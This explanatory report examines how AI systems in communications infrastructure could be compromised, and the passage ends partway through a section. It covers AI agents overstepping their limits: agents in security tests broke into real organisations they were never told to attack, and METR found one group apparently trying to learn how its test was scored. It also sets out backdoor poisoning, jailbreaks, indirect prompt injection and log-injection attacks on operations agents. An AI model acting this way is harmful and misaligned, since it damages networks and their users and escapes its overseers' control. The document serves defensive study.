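# Compromised AI in communications infrastructure: threat models, attack surfaces and defences

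## What does AI do to a message between sender and receiver?

Communications infrastructure is the equipment and software that carry calls, messages and posts between people, including radio masts, cables, telephone exchanges, mail and chat servers, and publishing platforms. For most of its history, it moved signals without processing their meaning. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work, adjusting mobile networks, translating calls as people speak, summarising mail and deciding which posts a reader sees.

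An *AI intermediary* is an AI system that routes, transforms, selects or answers messages between a sender and a receiver. It is *compromised* when it serves someone or something other than the users and the operator it should serve, whether the cause is an intruder, a dishonest employee or a fault in the model's training. How much harm a compromised intermediary can do depends a good deal on where it sits between the sender and the receiver.

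### A phone call

Suppose Alice calls her brother Bob. Her phone sends her voice by radio to a base station, the mast and equipment that serve her neighbourhood. A carrier's base stations together form its radio access network. AI is already used at this step. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* reports that the US carrier Verizon plans to roll out an Ericsson network controller nationwide in 2026, after live demonstrations in which AI steered traffic and changed the areas that antennas cover.

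The call travels from the base station to the carrier's core network over the transport network, which is mostly cables. The core checks that Alice is a subscriber, finds Bob's phone and sets up the connection, working with another carrier's core if necessary. The messages that locate subscribers and set up calls and texts are called *signalling*. Some carriers are still planning for AI at this step. The Saudi operator STC, for example, wants to build it deep into its core under a programme that runs to 2030, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (17-23 Oct 2026)*.

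Once the call connects, Alice's speech passes through the carriers' machines. Encryption protects it on the radio link, but the carriers can access the audio, so a carrier can insert an AI translator into the call. On Bob's phone, software from Apple or Google can answer an unknown caller and show him a transcript before he picks up.

A network's *control plane* decides where traffic goes, and its *data plane* carries that traffic. In *SDN*, Haleplidis describes software-defined networking, which makes this split explicit so that each side can develop separately. Alice's signalling belongs to the control plane and her voice to the data plane. Whoever holds the control plane learns *metadata*, meaning who communicates with whom, when, from where and how much, rather than what they say.

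### A private chat message

Alice then writes to Bob in a chat app such as Signal or WhatsApp. These apps use *end-to-end encryption* (E2EE), in which only the communicating devices hold the keys, so no one who carries the message can read it. Her phone encrypts the text, and her carrier delivers it to the chat company's server, where it waits until Bob's phone is online. Bob's app then decrypts it.

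This leaves little for AI to analyse between the sender's and receiver's devices. A spam filter on the company's server can detect an account that writes to thousands of strangers, because that pattern shows in the metadata, but it cannot read the messages. AI on the devices can. An iPhone can summarise message notifications on the lock screen, and Bob may never open the messages themselves. AI can analyse more of an ordinary email in transit, because the mail providers' servers usually hold it in a form that the providers can read.

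### A public post

Alice complains about her local hospital on a social network. Her app sends the post to the platform's servers, which store it and use classifiers (models that sort content into categories) to check for spam and banned material. When another user opens the app, a *ranking system* decides which posts that user sees and in what order. It gathers candidate posts, predicts how likely the user is to read, like or answer each one, and sorts them by those predictions.

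Alice chose who would receive her call and her chat message, but the ranking system largely determines who sees her post. The post may reach ten people or ten million, and she has no good way to find out why.

### Four positions for an AI intermediary

An AI intermediary can run the network, transform content, read and sort messages for a user, or rank public media. These roles differ in what the system receives and what it can change.

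An AI that runs the network works mainly on the control plane, where it processes measurements, alarms and some metadata, and changes settings and routes. It does not need the content of calls or messages. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, an AI agent (software that chooses its own steps toward a goal) built with Google's Gemini models, has been live in Germany since November 2025. *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, the company's own announcement, written by Geelen, reports that the agent triggered over 100 corrective actions by itself at Christmas markets in its first month. During the Carnival season of February 2026, it checked in advance the 611 mobile sites that served about 130 events. Five sites reached peak load, and the agent adjusted them.

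Few carriers give software that much freedom yet. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the mobile operators' alliance NGMN, puts most of them at Level 2 or 3 of an industry scale that runs up to 5. At those levels, AI automates isolated tasks and people still approve its decisions. Level 4, the next target, needs very little human intervention. Deutsche Telekom has designed a successor to RAN Guardian that covers the transport and core networks as well as radio, and in early 2026 it planned the first production releases for later that year. In a survey cited in TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*, 72% of communication providers believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it.

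An AI that transforms content, such as a translation or transcription system, sits on the data plane. It has to process the words themselves, and in translation its output replaces them. The US carrier T-Mobile has opened registration for a trial of call translation that runs inside its network, works on any phone and covers more than 50 languages (*America’s Best Network Unleashes Another World First*, 2026).

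An AI that reads and sorts messages for a user works at the receiving end, with the user's permission and after any decryption. In Gmail, for instance, Google's Gemini summarises long threads for the person who opens them.

An AI that ranks public media has influence by selecting who sees each item, even though it handles nothing secret. For example, X, formerly Twitter, orders its "For You" feed with a model that predicts which posts each user will react to.

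### What a caller loses when security fails

Security consists of several properties that can fail separately. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for authors of internet standards, lists confidentiality, integrity and authentication as the goals for communications, and adds the availability of the systems that carry them. Alice's call to Bob shows why each property matters.

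If *confidentiality* fails, a third person hears the call or reads a transcript of it. The call sounds the same as usual, so neither the sender nor the receiver finds out.

If *integrity* fails, Bob hears something other than what Alice said. Rescorla and Korver compare a letter in ink, from which it is hard to remove words without leaving a trace, with electronic messages, where all bits look alike and a forger can freely cut and recombine them. Live speech was long closer to the letter, but on a translated call it no longer is, because a machine already produces every word Bob hears in his own language.

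If *authenticity* fails, the person who answers Alice's call is not Bob, or Bob takes a call from someone pretending to be Alice. Rescorla and Korver note that a telephone caller can be fairly certain of reaching the number she dialled, while the person who answers, without caller ID, knows nothing about who is calling. A failure of authenticity also undermines other protections, because even a perfectly confidential line is of no use to Alice if an impostor is on it.

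If *availability* fails, the call does not connect, is cut off or comes too late. The failure can affect only calls to Bob's number, in which case Alice will probably assume that he is busy.

A 2023 draft definition submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists confidentiality, integrity and authenticity among the properties that end-to-end encrypted systems provide. Encryption cannot guarantee availability, because whoever carries an encrypted message can still drop it.

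### The attacker who carries every message

We can't say whether Alice is safe until we specify the danger. A *threat model* does this by stating what is to be protected, who attacks it, what the attacker can reach and what the attacker wants. Rescorla and Korver also use it to rule some threats out of scope, since a sufficiently determined and well-equipped attacker can defeat nearly any system.

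A system's *attack surface* is all the points at which an attacker can put data in, take data out or change how the system behaves. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, places these points on the system's boundary. AI tends to enlarge the attack surface. The network agents that NGMN describes take in alarms, trouble tickets, configuration settings and *telemetry* (the logs, measurements and alerts from which operators or their AI agents judge the state of a system). An attacker can try to plant false information in any of these. A mail assistant's attack surface includes every message a stranger sends, and a ranking system's includes every post and click.

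The standard attacker in the theory of secure communication comes from Dolev and Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). They asked what someone could achieve by controlling the network without being able to break the encryption. Their "saboteur" obtains every message that passes through the network and can hold back a message and send another in its place. He is also an ordinary user who can start conversations with anyone. His only aim is to obtain the secret text. Later researchers kept his powers but gave him more aims, and he appears in virtually all the work since, according to O'Reilly's textbook extract *The Dolev-Yao model*. In today's version, the attacker carries every message. He can read whatever is not encrypted, and he can drop, delay, replay, alter or forge any message.

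An example from the 1983 paper shows why strong encryption alone does not stop him. Write $E_B(M)$ for a message $M$ that only Bob can decrypt. Alice sends Bob $(A, E_B(M), B)$, that is, her name, the encrypted text and his name. Bob confirms receipt with $(B, E_A(M), A)$, the same text encrypted for Alice. The attacker, Z, proceeds as follows:

1. Z intercepts Alice's message.
2. Z sends Bob $(Z, E_B(M), B)$, the same encrypted text under Z's own name.
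3. Bob follows the rules and confirms receipt to Z with $(B, E_Z(M), Z)$.
4. Z decrypts this and has $M$.

The attack worked without breaking the cipher, because Bob followed the protocol and replied to Z. Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part lets Bob see that the text did not come from Z, and Dolev and Yao prove that this version withstands their saboteur. They then show that encrypting the message once more before adding the name makes the protocol breakable again, though it looks like an improvement. Z sends Bob's reply back to Alice in two new conversations, and she removes a layer of encryption each time.

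Z's trick is a kind of *man-in-the-middle attack*, in which a party on the path between two others reads or changes what they exchange. In the classic form that Rescorla and Korver describe, the attacker poses as Bob to Alice and as Alice to Bob. This form works whenever the protocol doesn't check identities, and reliably checking one side's identity is enough to prevent it.

### What AI adds

An AI intermediary on the channel has no power that an attacker who carries the messages lacks, so a protocol that is secure against that attacker is also secure against the AI, as long as the encryption is unbroken and the devices at both ends are uncompromised. AI changes what the attacker can do with messages it can read.

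The older attacks don't require an understanding of the message. In an example from Rescorla and Korver, an attacker who cannot read an encrypted order for a stock trade can still record it and replay it, so that the trade goes through twice. But an attacker must follow the conversation to suppress only those messages in which employees discuss a strike, or to move a meeting by an hour while keeping the tone of the message intact. Keyword lists do this badly because people paraphrase, joke and switch languages. Language models do it much better, and they can also write the replacement message.

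A compromised AI service can read or change messages for a great many people at once. *Confidentiality Threat Model* (Barnes, 2015) uses the term "pervasive attack" for an attack that uses access to a large number of points in the network, or that gains access to a large amount of traffic by other means. Mass collection of this kind long predates language models, but human attention limited its use, because a person can follow about one call at a time. When a model replaces the human listener, the limit is computing power, which the operator of a translation or sorting service has already paid for. A compromised service could also change one conversation in a million, and spot checks would probably miss the change because they would mostly sample unaltered conversations. These claims about compromised models are inferred from what such models do when they work properly, and how well they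 hold depends on where the model sits between sender and receiver.

AI departs more sharply from the older theory at the ends of the path. Rescorla and Korver assume that the channel is hostile and the end devices are uncompromised, and they call protection against a compromised end device "extraordinarily difficult". An assistant that reads Bob's mail for him operates at one of these ends. A call translator is positioned as a man in the middle, but Alice or Bob invited it, so it would pass any identity check. For encryption purposes, it receives Alice's words and sends new ones. In *RFC 3552 additions*, a proposal to amend the 2003 guide, Arkko and Farrell (2020) had already warned that a threat model limited to communications security may not entirely match reality.

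### Four grades of evidence

Dolev and Yao counted a protocol as insecure even if the attack depended on Alice starting a conversation that she might never start. Worst-case reasoning suits the design of protocols. It is a poor guide to the present danger from AI intermediaries, where almost any attack is conceivable and far fewer have happened. Four evidence grades keep these apart:

- *Observed in the wild*: someone used the attack against real people or organisations, and a record of it exists.
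- *Shown on a deployed product*: researchers made the attack work on a product in actual use, without real victims.
- *Shown in the laboratory*: the attack worked on a model, simulation or test network that researchers had set up for the purpose.
- *Argued only*: the known properties of the systems make the attack plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

The grade measures the evidence for an attack, not how bad the attack would be. It applies to the whole attack, including the AI's part in it. Spies and criminals have tapped telephones for generations, but that does not give a compromised translator that rewrites calls the same grade as a wiretap. An attack on a product keeps its grade after the vendor repairs the fault, so the report has to state the date and the repair alongside the grade.

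## How could such an AI be compromised?

An AI intermediary can end up serving the wrong party in five ways. Someone with authority over it can change its instructions, an outsider can plant bad examples in its training data, a stranger can hide commands in a message it reads, an intruder can break into the computers that host it, or the model can exceed its authority without any attacker. The attacks require very different levels of access, since anyone with an e-mail account can try hiding commands in a message, but usually only employees of the company running the AI can change its instructions.

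### A change ordered from inside

Operators steer an AI assistant largely through its *system prompt*, a block of instructions that the software places before every conversation. An employee can change how the assistant responds to every user by editing this text, which takes little skill and no training run.

Someone can compromise an AI by changing its prompt without authorisation, as xAI, Elon Musk's company, says happened to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in the early hours of May 14, 2025, Grok repeatedly gave users claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*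 (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had got around its existing review process for prompt changes.

Grok answers messages on a public platform, and it served whoever had written the edit until xAI reversed it. This route is therefore rated *observed in the wild*. However, the account of the cause comes from xAI, which has an obvious interest in blaming an unauthorised edit.

Users noticed the edit because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. An instruction to leave one company's name out of summaries would take effect only where that name came up, and each user would see at most one odd omission.

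xAI promised stricter review and began to publish its prompts on GitHub, a code-hosting site, so that the public could comment on every change, as IT-Online reports. Publication helps only if the published text is the text in use. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic material, which xAI blamed on an update to other code that feeds into the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI held partly responsible, about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, did not appear in the history of its published prompts.

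An executive or a government could order the same kind of edit. It would pass review, because the reviewers answer to the people who gave the order, and a secrecy requirement could keep it out of any public file. The operator also controls the surrounding code and the logs, so it could copy or alter messages without involving the model, which makes this the most powerful route. Grok's case isn't evidence that a government has used it, and the government-ordered version is *argued only*.

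### Poisoned training data

*Data poisoning* means planting examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker often wants to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a rare phrase in the input. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor.

Language models first learn from large collections of public text, in a stage called pretraining, so an attacker can try to compromise them by publishing web pages. How practical this is depends on how many pages the attacker needs. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more text.

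Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The other half, which were all in the two smallest sizes, received about 10 or 40. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

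The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly damaged text, and the poisoned models showed increases above 200. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion:

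$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, when developers train a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Souly and colleagues taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Developers often obtain fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, which an attacker could infiltrate.

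Gibberish is convenient to study because researchers can measure it directly after pretraining, as Anthropic explains in its account of the work. But it is a poor stand-in for the harm that matters most here. A translator that produced gibberish in response to a trigger would cut off the affected callers, and they would notice. A backdoor that changed the street where two people had agreed to meet would have to produce fluent speech with only that detail altered. Anthropic says it is unclear whether so few documents would suffice for more complex behaviour or for larger models. The study also did not establish whether the backdoor would survive *post-training*, the stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. In a side experiment with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text weakened the effect.

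*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addressed both gaps. The researchers trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program the attacker chose. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which can appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. With that trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string planted in text the agent read, such as a support ticket or the end of a log, worked on 10.5% of requests for the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and their scores on ordinary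 tasks did not reveal the backdoor.

So a harmful backdoor can survive clean post-training, but planting it took far more than 250 documents. A share of 0.1% corresponds to roughly 500,000 of the short documents that Hu and colleagues used. When they cut the number to 2,500, the planted string worked on 1.4% of requests, again counting a request as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. They ran that test on only one model. An attacker may still be able to reach the 0.1% share. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one common training dataset. Anthropic nevertheless considers getting the documents into a developer's dataset the harder part of the attack.

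Results differ on how well backdoors survive further training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on clean preference data, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The same kind of training barely affected Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which worked on 92.0% of requests before the training and 91.3% after. The two experiments planted different behaviours at different stages, so neither result can safely be generalised to commercial models.

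A defender who has the model's files can search them for a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers from fragments of the poisoned training examples, which backdoored models tend to leak. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner can succeed without recovering all of it. Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters and found few false alarms. It works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, so a backdoor that produces varied, plausible mistranslations would be harder to find. A carrier that rents a model over the internet cannot use the scanner, because it never receives the model's files.

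This route has been *shown in the laboratory*, but none of the experiments involved a working communications service. Call translators depend on speech models, which need separate tests.

### Instructions hidden in messages

In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI reads for its user, and the AI follows them. The attacker needs no access to the operator, the network or the training data. Dolev and Yao's saboteur could intercept every message and write to anyone as an ordinary user, but the second ability alone is enough for this attack.

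Suppose Bob asks his assistant to summarise a message from a stranger. The software joins the system prompt $s$, Bob's request $u$ and the stranger's message $d$ into one long sequence of tokens. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, and computes the probability of each token $y_t$ from everything before it:

$$P(y_t \mid s, u, d, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The model processes the operator's instructions and a stranger's text in the same way, as tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has learned only from examples how much weight to give them.

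Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. A well-written database program, for example, fixes the structure of a command before inserting the customer's text, so nothing the customer types can become part of the command. A language model has no such separate step. Training can make it much less likely to obey $d$, but does not rule it out. The developer can't block the influence of $d$ either, since a summary that did not depend on the message would be useless. The message has to affect what the summary contains without affecting what the assistant does, and inside the model only training enforces that distinction.

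Other kinds of software can reduce the danger by accepting input only from trusted parties, but communications systems can rarely do this. A hospital may call a patient from a number she has never seen, and a business wants mail from customers it has not met. A list of approved senders would block both, yet still let through a stranger's text forwarded by a friend. A network agent that never reads mail has a similar problem, because outsiders can influence some of the text in its logs.

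How much the attacker gains depends on what the AI is allowed to do. If it can only write summaries, the worst result is a false summary. If it can also search a mailbox and send mail, the hidden text may make it forward private messages. Bob may notice nothing, especially if he reads only the summary. The original message usually remains in storage, so an investigator who knows where to look can find the instructions later.

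A backdoor makes that search harder. The string planted in Hu and colleagues' experiment contained no instruction, so a filter looking for suspicious commands would have missed it.

Researchers have made indirect prompt injection work against mail assistants in actual use, so for those the grade is *shown on a deployed product*.

### A break-in at the host

An intruder can compromise an AI system without exploiting any weakness in the AI itself, by taking over the computers it runs on. With full control of them, the intruder can do most of what the operator can, such as reading the AI's inputs, rewriting its prompt or replacing the model.

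In November 2026 the security group Malbear Labs described an intrusion at a European telecom company, which it called Operation Snowball. Malbear had found the attacker's working folder left open on the internet, with more than 70 session transcripts and an AI agent's reports on its own progress. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agent spent more than two weeks attacking the company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. The agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash. The operator had used a *jailbreak* of about 78,000 characters, a prompt meant to disable a model's safeguards.

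The transcripts show the agent doing much of the work on its own. The operator chose the target network, put three machines off limits and otherwise sent brief messages such as "Go on". The agent got in through a flaw in Cisco BroadWorks, software that carriers use to provide calling services. Cisco had issued a fix for the flaw in August. When security software blocked one attempt, the agent changed its approach without being told to. When the defences stopped a tool for moving traffic through the network, the agent wrote a replacement. Malbear also found the agent extracting dozens of sets of login details, private keys and account data from a healthcare organisation.

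The larger claims come from the agent's own reports, which state that it reached subscriber billing records and a database holding what Malbear described as millions of patient records. Malbear's account does not say whether it checked this with any victim, how much data left the network or whether the agent breached all 13 organisations. No third party has checked the scale either, according to Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट*. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* nevertheless presents access to the patient records as a fact. The agent's reports are weak evidence of success because, according to the same article, it treated the campaign as a game and awarded itself points for each successful break-in, up to 2,000 for the security platform.

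In this case the AI was the intruder's tool. Nobody has reported that the AI altered an AI system belonging to the telecom company, or that the company had one within reach. Operation Snowball therefore supports grading the first half of this route, getting into a carrier's network, as *observed in the wild*. The second half, taking over an AI intermediary from there, remains *argued only*.

Google has reported that suspected members of a hacking group edited the configuration files of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, at cryptocurrency firms on two continents, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. An attacker with access to a carrier's machines could try the same on an assistant there.

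*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, according to Google's analysts, the AI attack tools they have examined sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though the analysts expect this to change. Google also found a system that compared software before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, and wrote and launched an attack with no human involved. Such attacks will increase the risk for carriers that take months to install updates because they fear interrupting service.

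### Unauthorised action with no attacker

An AI agent can also exceed its authority when nobody has tampered with it. The Snowball agent stayed within its authority. Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, told the newspaper Metro that it had done what its operator set it up to do, Știrile ProTV reports. Other agents overstepped in 2026, and the clearest evidence comes from the companies that built them.

In an incident report of August 2026, OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

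These reports show that agents can attack real organisations that nobody told them to attack, and that the barriers around a test can fail to stop them. Unauthorised action by AI agents in general has the grade *observed in the wild*.

None of these incidents involved an AI running a communications network. The agents were taking part in security tests, so breaking into computers was already part of their work. An agent that balances traffic between radio masts has a very different task. However, Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian already changes settings on a live network by itself, and an agent of that kind could do damage without breaking in anywhere, using the access its operator had given it. Whether it would do so can only be inferred, so this route is *argued only* for network agents.

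Such a fault could also be hard to spot. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and the breaches Anthropic disclosed at the end of July dated back as far as April. In those cases, a victim outside the company could at least raise the alarm. Security software that looks for intruders might miss a network agent that misused its own valid credentials. The carrier would have to compare each of the agent's actions with its permissions, using logs the agent cannot edit.

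## What could a compromised AI do to the routing of calls and messages?

A network agent that worked against its users could cut people off, send their calls and texts to someone else, copy their traffic, or delay chosen messages. People have already caused outages, diverted texts and copied call records without AI, partly because routing systems accept much of the information they receive from other networks without requiring proof. How much an agent could do depends on which of those systems its operator lets it change.

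### How the internet chooses a route

Alice's chat message crosses several companies' networks on its way to the chat server. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the *Border Gateway Protocol* (BGP) to exchange routes to each address. A network announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it can deliver to. Each neighbour that accepts the announcement adds its own number to the path listed there and passes the announcement on. If a router receives several routes to the same block, it chooses first by its owner's commercial preferences and then usually by the shortest path.

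When announced address blocks overlap, routers follow the smaller one. A block written as $/n$ fixes the first $n$ bits of a 32-bit IPv4 address, so it contains $2^{32-n}$ addresses. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, under government orders to cut off access to YouTube inside the country, announced a $/24$ block of 256 addresses that lay inside YouTube's own $/22$ block of 1,024. The announcement leaked to the rest of the internet through another carrier. Because this block was smaller, routers around the world sent much of YouTube's traffic to Pakistan for about two hours.

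Those routers followed BGP correctly. The original protocol does not check whether a network is entitled to the addresses it announces, although many networks now check signed records that close part of this gap.

### What one wrong change did to Facebook

A network can also disappear from BGP. On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who ran Facebook's infrastructure, explained the next day that staff doing routine maintenance had issued a command meant to assess capacity on the company's backbone, the private network that joins its data centres. The command shut down every backbone connection. An auditing tool should have stopped it, but a bug in the tool let it through.

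Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, were at smaller sites around the world. Engineers had programmed them to withdraw their BGP announcements automatically if they lost contact with the data centres, because losing contact normally meant a fault at one site. This time every site lost contact at once, so all the servers withdrew their announcements. The servers still worked, but nobody outside could reach them. The failure also disabled many of the tools that engineers would have used to repair it, so they had to go to the data centres in person, where physical security slowed them down.

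The withdrawal rule is the part of the Facebook outage most relevant to AI agents. It made sense for a fault at one site, but was disastrous when all sites reported the same fault. An agent that steers traffic around failures relies on similar local evidence, so an attacker who planted false reports at many sites at once could lead it to take healthy equipment out of service. Neither an attacker nor an AI agent caused the outage, so although it shows how much damage one bad change can do, it is little evidence of how easily someone could get an AI to make one.

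### How a phone network finds Bob

Telephone calls and texts depend on a different system. Bob's carrier, his home network, keeps a database that records which network is serving his phone. When he lands in Tokyo and switches the phone on, a Japanese carrier sends his home network an UpdateLocation message reporting that it is now serving him, and the home network updates his entry. If Alice then texts him, the database supplies the new entry and the text goes to Tokyo.

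Older mobile networks exchange such messages through a set of protocols called SS7. Fourth-generation networks use a newer protocol, Diameter, which has an equivalent message. Both kinds of traffic cross the IPX, a private network that carriers share. Home networks accept most messages from foreign carriers because roaming would stop if they refused them. This is a weakness because the claim about Bob's phone comes from the other carrier, and the home network has no independent proof that his phone is there.

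Diameter's design includes encryption and ways for networks to authenticate each other. But carriers have not fully deployed these protections and still rely on the kind of trust that SS7 assumed, according to CNews' *Сотовые сети превратились в инструмент международной слежки* (2026), a Russian summary of research by Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance.

### What people have done with this trust

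In *The Enemy Within. Tracking LIMINAL PANDA and SilentAir through Mobile Networks* (2026), the telecom software company Enea, which sells firewalls for signalling traffic, documented how a spying group abused that traffic. The group, which Enea calls SilentAir, had taken over equipment inside mobile operators in at least six Asian countries. According to The Hacker News' *SilentAir Hijacks Asian Telecom Networks to Intercept SMS 2FA Codes* (2026), it sent false UpdateLocation messages to the home networks of selected people, mostly in Taiwan, claiming that the hijacked equipment was now serving their phones. If a home network accepted the claim, it diverted the target's calls and texts to the attackers.

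For some targets, Enea saw the attackers intercept login codes sent by text immediately after the diversion took effect. It gave no similar evidence for voice calls and did not say whether the attackers got into any account. Interception made up 18.3% of SilentAir's attacks, compared with 2.1% for a typical surveillance company in Enea's earlier research. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hacked Asian Telcos Used to Intercept Taiwanese Calls and Texts* reports that most of the rest were silent SMS, texts that never show on the phone. Enea is highly confident that a state-level group was responsible. It links the group to China with low confidence, citing signs such as working hours that match China's time zone and lulls over Chinese holidays.

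Enea concluded that no outsider was forging the operators' signalling addresses after it saw equipment inside one operator both send and receive attack commands. An analyst who writes as Wes for the security newsletter AlphaHunt Converge has moderate confidence in that conclusion. In *The Trusted Carrier Was Also the Attack Source* (2026), he points out that Enea has not published the recorded traffic and could not analyse the malware it believes the group used. More broadly, he argues that a legitimate address shows which network a message came from but not who controlled the equipment there. The same would be true if a carrier's own AI agent ordered a diversion.

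Other groups have used signalling to locate people. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* (2026) describes two campaigns that combined 3G and 4G signalling. One also sent texts containing hidden commands for the SIM card, intended to make the phone reveal its location. Citizen Lab suspects that commercial surveillance companies were behind the campaigns. Their tools could impersonate operators and steer messages along particular paths between networks to get around defences. CNews puts the total at more than 500 tracking attempts between November 2022 and 2025, in countries including Thailand, South Africa and Norway. The inquiry began after someone tracked a Middle Eastern businessman for four hours.

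Salt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese government, copied information from inside American carriers. Capacity's *Chinese hackers secretly infiltrated Asian telcos for years, report finds* lists Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen as targets, to varying degrees. In a joint statement of November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the intruders had stolen customers' call records, accessed the private communications of a few people (mainly in government or politics), and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. Enea's white paper *The Silent Data Breach Undermining National Security* says the attacks exposed the personal data of millions of users.

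These accounts show that someone who controls signalling, or has a position inside a carrier, can do real harm to chosen people. None of them involves a compromised network AI. It remains uncertain whether an AI agent will have that control and whether an attacker could use the agent to cause such harm.

### How much authority network AI has

Reuters reported on October 23, 2026 that executives of AT&T and T-Mobile think fully autonomous networks are years away. It quoted AT&T's technology chief, Jeremy Legg, as saying that people still have to solve the complex problems. That fits NGMN's finding that most carriers are at Level 2 or 3 of the autonomy scale.

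AT&T and T-Mobile already let software make some changes by itself. AT&T's software analyses trouble tickets, looks for likely repairs and in some cases carries them out. T-Mobile uses AI to adjust antennas when nearby sites go down. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, T-Mobile's self-organising network restored coverage to about 66% of customers within an hour and 90% within eight hours, according to the company's technology chief, John Saw.

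An agent that controls antennas could leave a neighbourhood with poor coverage or none, but could not send Bob's texts to a stranger. To do that, it would need to change his entry in the subscriber database, or the routes at the carrier's border with other networks. Carriers have announced plans to use AI in the core, which contains the subscriber database. TelecomTV's *What's up with… WhatsApp, 6G testing, China Unicom* reports that China Unicom claims to be the first operator to take part in an autonomy assessment on a commercial live network, and says the assessment was of its core platform. None of these announcements shows that an AI agent can rewrite subscriber entries or border routes without a person's approval.

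A carrier's average level of autonomy is a poor measure of the danger, because a carrier could be at Level 3 overall and still let one agent change something critical. Judging the risk would require a list of the commands each agent can issue without approval, which carriers do not generally publish.

### A false diagnosis in the logs

An attacker who cannot log in to a network may still be able to influence what its AI agent reads. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents for IT operations. When an alert arrives, these agents search the telemetry for the cause, then propose or carry out a repair.

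The attack exploits the fact that good software logs its errors in detail. If someone asks a website for a page that does not exist, the log usually records what they asked for, so an outsider can put text into the log by making a request that fails. The attack then has three steps:

1. The attacker sends many faulty requests, with a false explanation of the errors and a harmful "repair" written into them.
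2. The errors set off an alert, which starts the agent.
3. The agent finds the false explanation in the log and adopts the repair, which leaves the system open to a break-in.

The attacker needs no password and doesn't need to know which model the agent uses. The attack resembles indirect prompt injection, but the planted text looks like a diagnosis rather than an order. Pasquini and colleagues call it "adversarial reward-hacking" because the text offers the agent an easy way to complete its task.

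They ran the attack on three web applications in a test environment: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service. They used two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version). The three harmful repairs were adding the attacker's software source, going back to a version with a known security hole, and weakening a security setting. They tried each of the $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 36$ combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials.

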